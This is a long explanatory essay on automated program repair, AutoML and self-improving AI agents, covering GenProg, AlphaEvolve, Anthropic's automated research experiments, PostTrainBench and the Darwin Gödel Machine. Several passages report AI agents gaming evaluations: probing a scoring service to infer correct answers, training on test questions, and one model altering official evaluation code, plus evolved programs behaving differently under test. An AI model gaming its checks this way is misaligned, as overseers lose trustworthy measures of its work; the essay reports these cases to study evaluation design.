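Unlike a compiler, which is supposed to preserve a program's meaning, a repair tool has to change it. GenProg, an automatic repair tool for C programs, takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The tests the program already passes represent behaviour the repair should preserve.

GenProg estimates where the bug is by giving a weight of 1 to each statement that runs only in failing tests, 0.1 to each that also runs in passing tests, and 0 to those that never run. It then chooses statements according to these weights and deletes them, replaces them or inserts other statements before them. The inserted code always comes from elsewhere in the same program, since a programmer who made a mistake in one place may have done the same thing correctly in another.

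A candidate repair, or patch, is a list of these edits. GenProg scores each patch by how many tests the patched program passes, counting twice each test that the original program failed. It favours higher-scoring patches, combines and mutates them, and repeats this until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code. They reported repairs for 55. On average, a successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing.

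Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 produced the right output on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them, and only five were correct. Those five fixed two of the 105 bugs. Of the 110 patches, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early.

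| Result for the 105 bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| GenProg reported a repair | 55 |
| At least one patch really passed the tests | 18 |
| At least one patch was correct | 2 |

Much of the drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty checking. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a program that produced the wrong image could still pass. The tests for PHP, a programming language for websites, came from PHP's own developers. But the script that ran them was itself a PHP program, and GenProg's test system ran it using the patched version of PHP. If a patch damaged PHP so badly that the script crashed, the system would record a pass.

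Patches that actually passed the tests were often wrong because the tests covered so little. For example, libtiff had a faulty check for numbers too large to store. One test exposed the fault, but no test would have failed without the check. GenProg removed the check, which reintroduced an old security hole. Qi and colleagues built a much simpler tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs, one more than GenProg, which suggests that GenProg's elaborate search added little on these bugs.

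Better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test system, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found no patches.

The method was therefore also at fault. For most of the bugs, only one test failed at the start, so GenProg's score couldn't distinguish a nearly correct patch from a useless one. Its possible edits also included few correct patches. The possible edits of a later tool, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg's included only three of these. Prophet, which learned from past human repairs what a good patch looks like, correctly fixed 14 of the bugs. Computing power was not the main shortage, since GenProg's patches took little of it to produce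 and were almost always wrong.

### Independent tests and language models

Smith, Barr, Le Goues and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty versions of small programs that students had submitted for a programming course. Each assignment had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one mostly generated by a program that explored the paths through a correct solution. They gave GenProg the instructor's tests and held back the other set to test its repairs.

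The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests that GenProg had used but only 75% of the held-out tests. More complete tests led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and a similar tool were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. This is a bad sign for self-improvement, because a change to a capable agent can damage a lot of working behaviour. The students' own repairs also fit their tests too closely, and neither tool did significantly better than the students.

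Language models have since changed how bugs are repaired much more than how repairs are checked. Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 read the bug report and the surrounding code, then write new code, so they routinely fix bugs that GenProg could never have fixed by copying statements. Benchmarks for these agents still usually count a bug as fixed if a set of tests passes. In June 2025, the software-testing conference ISSTA featured the paper by Qi and colleagues in its "most influential paper" talk.

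The same tests can give much better results with a better source of patches. Suppose that correct patches always pass and that 5% of wrong patches also pass. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, only about 2% of the patches that pass will be correct, but if half the candidates are correct, about 95% will be. Language models have moved repair towards the second case by raising the share of candidates that are correct. This advantage shrinks if a model also learns to write wrong patches that are more likely to pass.

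### Programs that evolved to fit the score

GenProg is an example of digital evolution, in which a computer copies and varies programs or designs and keeps the ones that score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can go wrong. The accounts show how such failures happen, but they were chosen as the best stories from 90 submissions, so they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

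In one test, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers eventually got working repairs by correcting the scoring or prohibiting certain actions.

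Simulators can fail in the same way. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a ship. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, although a real landing would have been disastrous.

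Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the problem of testing an AI agent. He wanted to prevent small programs that copied themselves from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always used the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs.

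Ofria changed the test inputs to match the variety in the main environment, but this only partly solved the problem. Some programs still performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still spread faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each line of programs in the main environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors. Selection alone had produced programs that behaved differently under test, although none could edit the test or had any intention of deceiving him.

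Correcting the evaluator doesn't always solve the problem. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Optimisers that check every input

Program optimisers have done much better. They try to make code faster without changing what it computes, which gives them an exact standard of correctness. Suppose an optimiser replaces x / 2 with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right. For whole numbers in C, the two operations give the same result whenever x is positive. For example, both give 3 when x is 7. But when x is −3, division gives −1 and the usual shift gives −2, so tests with only positive numbers would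 miss the difference.

An equivalence check looks for any input on which the two pieces of code give different results. It translates the question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds such an input or proves that there isn't one. Here the solver would find a negative odd number, and the optimiser would reject the change.

STOKE, a research optimiser from Stanford, shows that a random search can be quite safe if its results are checked strictly. Like GenProg, it makes random edits, in its case to short pieces of machine code, and uses tests to discard most bad candidates quickly. But it accepts a rewrite only after a solver has proved it equivalent to the original. Some of the resulting code was faster than the output of standard compilers at their highest optimisation settings.

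As Wheeler notes, no general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, so optimisers check small pieces of code and reject changes that the solver can't prove equivalent. They lose some good rewrites this way, but this only leaves the program slower than it could be. The proof also depends on an accurate description of the processor and a solver without bugs. It shows only that the new code does the same thing as the old code, so the optimiser still has to measure whether the new code is faster.

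CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Its developers proved that its translations always preserve the meaning of the source program, using software called a proof assistant to check each step of the proof. They therefore did not need to check each compiled program separately.

### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

Whether these checks worked depended on how demanding they were as well as on their independence. GenProg's tests mostly came from the developers of the programs it was repairing, who had no stake in its success, but the tests covered too little of what those programs were supposed to do. Double-compiling used an independent compiler and required the results to match bit for bit. An equivalence check is just as demanding, because it rejects a change if even one input gives a different result.

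These strict checks need something to compare the new program with. A compiler's output can be checked against the source code and the language specification, and an optimiser's output against the original program. When an agent rewrites its instructions or retrains its model, the aim is to change its behaviour, so an equivalence check would reject the intended changes. No specification defines "more capable" across all future tasks. In this respect, self-improvement is closer to program repair, and people can usually test it only on a sample of tasks.

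Double-compiling also relies on source code that people can review. An agent's scaffold has such code, but its model doesn't. The training program and data determine the model's weights, apart from some randomness, but nobody can work out how the model will behave by reading the program and data. Even if an outside group retrained a model and got identical weights, this would confirm where the weights came from, but not that the model was safe or better than the last one.

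Some changes to an agent, like a compiler's, should leave behaviour the same. If an agent rewrites its file-search tool to run faster, the gate can require the new tool to return the same files as the old one. It might also require a proof if the tool is simple enough. The less certain tests could then be kept for changes that are meant to alter the agent's behaviour. Ofria's experiment is a reason to keep measuring those changes during the agent's ordinary work, after they have passed their tests.

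## What has automated machine learning automated?

A training run sets a model's weights automatically, but people have traditionally chosen things such as the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights and many numerical settings. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, leaves some of these choices to a search program. Its evaluator is usually better than the test suites GenProg relied on, because it scores each trained model on a large set of examples not used in training.

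The search has a simple form:

best design = the a in A with the highest score(a)

Here a is one candidate, A is the search space (every candidate that the search may try), and score(a) is how well a model does after training with a. People define A and choose the score. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a system into a search space, a search method that picks the next candidate, and an evaluation method that estimates how good that candidate is. Researchers put much of their ingenuity into the search method but took some years to check how much it contributed.

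### Searching for settings

The oldest branch of automated machine learning searches for good values of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and takes too long if it is too low.

Trying random combinations of settings works surprisingly well. If 5% of the combinations in the search space are good, 60 random trials have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. The number of settings doesn't affect this chance, but people have to choose a space in which 5% of the combinations are good.

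In 2012, Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. They tuned nine settings of a network that classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. After dozens of training runs, the error rate was about 15%, compared with 18% for settings chosen by an expert. Later methods saved computing time by starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early, though this could discard a candidate that would have improved late.

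### Searching for network designs

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the layout of the network. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to write descriptions of others, using each described network's accuracy as the reward. They ran 800 graphics processors at a time and trained 12,800 designs on CIFAR-10. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design.

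Li and Talwalkar note that this first generation of methods needed thousands of days of processor time. Later methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, let all the candidates share one set of weights, so a whole search took about as much computation as training a single network. They also searched a smaller space, designing a building block called a cell rather than an entire network. The system repeated this cell in a pattern that people had usually fixed in advance.

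Li and Talwalkar then compared architecture search with random search, a comparison most earlier papers had left out or done badly. They picked designs at random from DARTS's search space, stopped the weak ones early, and used about as much computing time as DARTS. Their error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, while the published figure for ENAS was 2.89%. DARTS was still ahead, but by much less than earlier comparisons with random search had suggested. Combining random search with shared weights gave the best result that any architecture search had reported on a standard language task. They also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

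In 2020, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight search methods with the average of randomly chosen designs from each method's own space. This comparison removes any advantage from a well-designed space or a better training recipe. Many of the methods struggled to beat the average design. In the DARTS space, nearly all designs had similar accuracy, and the training recipe affected the results more than the choice of design. The hand-designed part of the network also mattered more than the part the search chose.

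So architecture search did produce excellent networks, but people had already done much of the work by choosing a space in which most designs were good. These controls show that a system's final accuracy is weak evidence of how clever its search was, though not that search is useless, since even a random search has to train and compare its candidates. Likewise, an agent's final performance is weak evidence of how clever its search was if its scaffold already contained its developers' best ideas.

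### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that updates the weights during training. In its simplest form it is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how the error changes as the weight increases. A learned optimiser replaces this formula with a small neural network, which researchers train on many tasks so that its updates reduce the error quickly. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, trace such attempts back to 1991. They note that the results can work well but are hard to interpret, which is why some researchers search for a readable formula instead.

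The attempt that used the most computing power was VeLO, which Google researchers released in 2022 after training it for about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). They reported that it needed no tuning and was over four times faster than a tuned standard optimiser on half of their test tasks. As with architecture search, the gain shrank when other people chose the comparison. The following year, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on an outside benchmark and found that it did have a setting that needed tuning, was no faster than its competitors, and did not consistently produce better final results.

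### A much wider search space

One way to test how much automated machine learning depends on hand-designed search spaces is to remove most of the human design. AutoML-Zero did this by searching for complete learning algorithms built from 65 basic operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

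Each candidate was a program with three functions. Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn changed the memory after the program saw the correct answer. All three functions started empty. In each round, the system took a small random group of programs, copied the best one, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program from the population.

Even for a trivial task, good programs in this space could be as rare as one in 10^12. The system could test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, so a random search on a thousand cores would need more than a day to find one. Evolutionary search did much better. Starting from empty programs, it found a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent. On simple image tasks, it also found known techniques such as averaging the weights over time. The researchers used separate tasks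 for searching, selecting and final testing, and the gains carried over to image collections that the search had not used.

The experiment shows that a search can rediscover some machine learning ideas with little guidance, but people already had those ideas, and they appeared in tiny models. Real and colleagues mention Eurisko as a forerunner with similar goals, though they dropped its requirement that programs improve themselves. People still chose the tasks, wrote the loop that called Predict and Learn on one example after another, and built the infrastructure that made such fast testing possible.

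### Language models as proposers

AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, so nearly all of its changes were useless. Language models propose sensible changes much more often, as they do in program repair, so a search can work even in the space of all Python programs.

Google DeepMind tried this in 2023 with FunSearch. One task was to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid where no three points are in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and a program written by FunSearch built one with 512. A computer could fully check that no three of those points were in a line, so nobody had to trust the model.

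Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can change whole codebases instead of single functions. It repeats four steps:

1. Software builds a prompt that includes some of the best programs found so far.
2. Language models propose changes to a program.
3. A fixed evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system stores good programs, which then appear in later prompts.

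AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger model to suggest fewer but better ones. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the code must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide and had been in use for over a year when the company reported it. Even these small percentages are worth a lot of money because Google spends so much on computing.

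AlphaEvolve has therefore sped up the training of its own successors, though that alone is not recursive self-improvement. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It also took two days to improve the rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind selected these successes and doesn't say how many attempts failed.

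### Autoresearch and the larger model

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. It let a coding agent edit the program that trained nanochat, his small language model. The agent proposed a change, trained the model for a few minutes and kept the change only if the model got better at predicting text it had not trained on. The model and its training process were 630 lines of Python, according to Fortune (2026).

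After about 700 experiments, the agent had found about 20 improvements. Karpathy had run the search on a 12-layer model, and the changes still worked when he tested them on a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Schmid adds that the company Prime Intellect later extended the same loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

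Several of the improvements were better values for ordinary hyperparameters, which an older search method might also have found. But *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists others, including a fix for a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention spread too thinly over the text. Nobody had noticed that the multiplier was missing, so it would not have been on a list of settings to tune. The agent could find the problem because it searched over changes to the program itself.

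Testing on the larger model was an important check because, after 700 attempts to improve one score, some of the surviving changes could have been lucky or could have suited only the small model. But the check was limited, since the larger model was still tiny by commercial standards and had the same basic design. Karpathy expected the leading laboratories to use the same approach at scale and called the remaining difficulty "just engineering".

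### Two experiments at Anthropic

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

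The company warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as one that would apply to real training, because the figure depends on how much the starting code could be improved. AlphaEvolve saved only 1% on Gemini, where Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same program. The comparison with a person is also striking, although a researcher who worked for a week would presumably get well past a fourfold speedup.

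Anthropic's other experiment was closer to ordinary research. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score)

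A method gets 0 if the student, the strong model, does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They designed their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a separate scoring service. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000.

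The researchers also helped by giving each agent a different, vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. But imposing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made the agents do worse than when they organised their own work.

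The agents could also submit an unlimited number of predictions, so the test scores increasingly guided their search. Some agents trained with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not expected any of these tricks. They disqualified the ones they found, but the risk of overfitting made tests on other data more important.

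Those tests gave mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. They also think they may have applied it badly, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the best methods would transfer.

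A later project had more success with larger models. Anthropic had Claude search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial shows that agents can do useful work on a large commercial model, but it didn't test whether methods transfer from smaller models, because Sonnet 5 searched on the large model itself.

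Claude also beat 28 human safety researchers in that project, though they had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their methods. Its ideas were mostly refinements of published ones. On flattery, 98% of the methods it proposed used the same known technique.

### Carrying out a plan and rethinking it

Both Anthropic projects gave the agents a narrow target. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, is a broader test. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small untuned model, a target benchmark, one powerful processor and ten hours. They repeated this for four models and seven benchmarks.

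| System | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Untuned models | 7.5 |
| Untuned models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Best agent, March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, November 2026 | 39.0 |
| The developers' own tuned versions | 51.1 |

The score of 18.1 suggests that much of what the early agents taught the models was how to format an answer. Agents did beat the developers on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was training only for that task, while Google had trained its version for many purposes. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already tuned.

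An average score can't tell us whether an agent failed because it carried out a good plan badly or because it kept to a bad plan. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separate the two. They define a strategy as a choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Everything else, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the learning rate, is execution. If an agent never leaves its first strategy, its shortfall has two parts:

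total gap = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

V is the best score the agent reached, V*(s₁) is the best score possible with its first strategy, and V* is the best possible with any strategy. Better execution can shrink only the second bracket.

Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. Among 3,557 pairs of successive training experiments, the agent changed strategy in only 74, or 2.1%. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which slightly overstates the evidence, since they could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the runs.

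An agent that rarely switches strategies may have started with the best one, so the researchers tried to find out what would make an agent switch and whether switching would help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap to the developers' version of one small model, compared with 49% without it. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one run, the reviewer repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The agent wrote the code but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variations of its original approach.

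The researchers then went back to the middle of three completed runs and started new branches from the same point, with the same time remaining.

| Benchmark | Agent's original continuation | Told to reconsider | Told which strategy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

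The agent kept its strategy every time it was told only to reconsider, but when the instruction named an alternative, it carried that out competently and did better. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent had the skill and resources to change strategy but did not decide to do so.

That conclusion is stronger than three branches can support. The researchers chose the branching points and the alternatives after seeing how the original runs had turned out. The AIME difference could be chance. Opus 4.6 was also several versions old by then. The researchers had preferred it because newer models were less consistent, and in some runs Claude Fable 5 gamed the test by changing the official evaluation code. Still, the reviewer's ignored suggestions and the 2.1% switching rate also support the conclusion.

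A better scaffold also seems to help with this problem. *TrainExplorer* (2026) first compiles a list of training strategies from more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the process at a time so that the agent can tell which change helped. Its rate of changing strategy was 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same underlying model, it scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench, while Claude Code scored 31.7. In a smaller comparison on one of the four models, removing the list cut the score from 37.8 to 32.5. An agent can therefore explore more widely if it has a list of alternatives, but here people decided that it needed one and built the system that supplied it.

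### What people still supplied

The search space has grown from a few settings to almost any change an agent can write in code, but people's role has stayed similar.

| Work | What the search could change | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | The cells of a network | The rest of the network, the training recipe and the data |
| AutoML-Zero | The learning algorithm | The basic operations, the three-function form and the tasks |
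| AlphaEvolve | A program | The problem, a starting program and the evaluator |
| Autoresearch | The code that trains a small model | The original code, the score and the check on a larger model |
| Anthropic's speed test | The speed of a training program | The program and its correctness checks |
| Weak-to-strong project | The training method | The problem, the starting directions, the data and the score |
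| PostTrainBench | The training data and method | The untuned model, the target and the time limit |

Supplying these things can be harder than it looks. Google DeepMind says it set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematics problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system spent many months refining their goals. They often discovered a hidden requirement only when AlphaEvolve produced a solution that violated it, much as the physicists who searched for arrangements of carbon atoms had.

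Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most problems in AI safety lack. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in such research to move from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can improve against without overfitting. Their agents found ways around an evaluation the researchers had worked hard to protect.

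## How do current agents rewrite their own code, and how much do they gain?

The coding agent in Karpathy's autoresearch changed a training program but not itself. Other researchers apply the same kind of search to the agent's own scaffold, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early example, STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer). They wrote an "improver", a program that used a language model to find better versions of whatever program it received, and then had it improve its own code. *Dalek* (2026) notes that average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

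SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), is a coding agent that both solves programming tasks and edits its own source code. Each round starts from the best version so far. The search can get stuck this way, because the best version may have no easy improvements left while a slightly worse one has many. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tries to avoid this by keeping the worse versions too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

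The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests and added an archive of working agents. The search began with one simple agent and repeated five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a log of a task that the parent failed to another model, OpenAI's o1, which suggests one general improvement.
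3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, producing a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the best children then face another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A separate model, o1, diagnosed the agent's failures because it was better at reasoning than the other models available. It saw the benchmark's hidden tests along with each log, so it could in principle have suggested writing the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

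The gate in step 5 admits a child to the archive even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent. The child's score affects only its chance of becoming a parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that required immediate improvement would have rejected them.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. Each agent's chance is proportional to

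weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, which is 0.5 for its score times 0.2 for its number of children. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be chosen. The agents could rewrite their own tools and instructions, but not this selection rule, the archive or the tests.

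### What it found, and at what cost

The search ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The best agent reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

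Many of the changes were sensible and unsurprising. The first agent could view or overwrite only whole files, while its descendants could view a range of lines and replace a piece of text. Later versions made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best one. The final agent nearly matched OpenHands, a leading open-source agent, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The search had therefore started with a deliberately crude agent and reached about the level human developers had achieved by then.

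Making several attempts also costs more, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents were more expensive to run. Zhou and colleagues would measure the gain on an equal budget, where it could be much smaller than 30 points. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study in which automatic changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat spending more computation on each answer.

Zhang and colleagues did test which parts of their method mattered, by removing or replacing them one at a time.

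| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always start from the best agent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the first agent wrote all the changes, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so most of the gain did not depend on the agent becoming a better improver. The other 11 points may have come from better improvers. In the full search, 51% of the children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent wrote them. But the full search cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version without self-improvement and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the 11 points may have come from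 the extra spending or from luck.

The best SWE-bench agent also worked with a newer model, solving 59.5% of the tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent solved only 19.0% with the newer model, no more than it had with the old one, so a poor scaffold can prevent a better model from improving results. The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini transferred much less well. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with either Claude model, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

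The models and main benchmark behind the 2025 results are now out of date. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) treats that benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, as historical context because it no longer reliably separates the leading coding systems. The 2025 results are still useful for comparing search methods, but they give little idea of how much a current agent would gain.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

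*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that good coders are also good at improving themselves. It compared agents' scores with the best score that any of their descendants reached. The correlation was weak, ranging from 0.27 to 0.44 across two benchmarks for the scores that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine used to choose parents.

Their alternative judges an agent by its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

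lineage score = successes in the lineage / (successes + failures in the lineage)

Suppose the search must choose between two parents, each of which already has two children, and that every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 24 of 60, or 40% |
| Agent B | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 32 of 60, or 53% |

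Agent A has the highest score of the six, so a search that always starts from the best agent would choose it. But both of A's children are much worse than A, while both of B's are slightly better than B. The lineage score ranks B higher, and B's code seems easier to improve. The lineage score is also less noisy than a single agent's score, because it uses 60 results instead of 20.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which lineage to expand. It draws a random number for each lineage from a range of plausible success rates and expands the lineage with the highest draw. The range is wider when there are few results, so a little-tested lineage is sometimes chosen over one with a higher score. The search also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. Its rule allows about 55 agents for 800 task attempts, whereas testing each agent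 60 times would allow only 13.

The lineage score correlated better with the later success of descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. The evidence that an agent's own score is a poor guide is therefore stronger than the evidence that the lineage score is a good one.

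The practical gain was mainly in efficiency. All three methods started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The difference between the last two is only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time. (SICA's run broke down partway through because its inputs became too long for the model.)

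In a larger run of 8,000 attempts, an agent using GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it improved less, from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people, solved one task fewer with the same model (39.6%). Wang and colleagues base their claim of human-level performance on a test of the new scaffold with the full GPT-5, in which it solved 48.8% of these tasks. The best officially checked agent built by people, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%. Those two agents used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

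### The same searches with newer models

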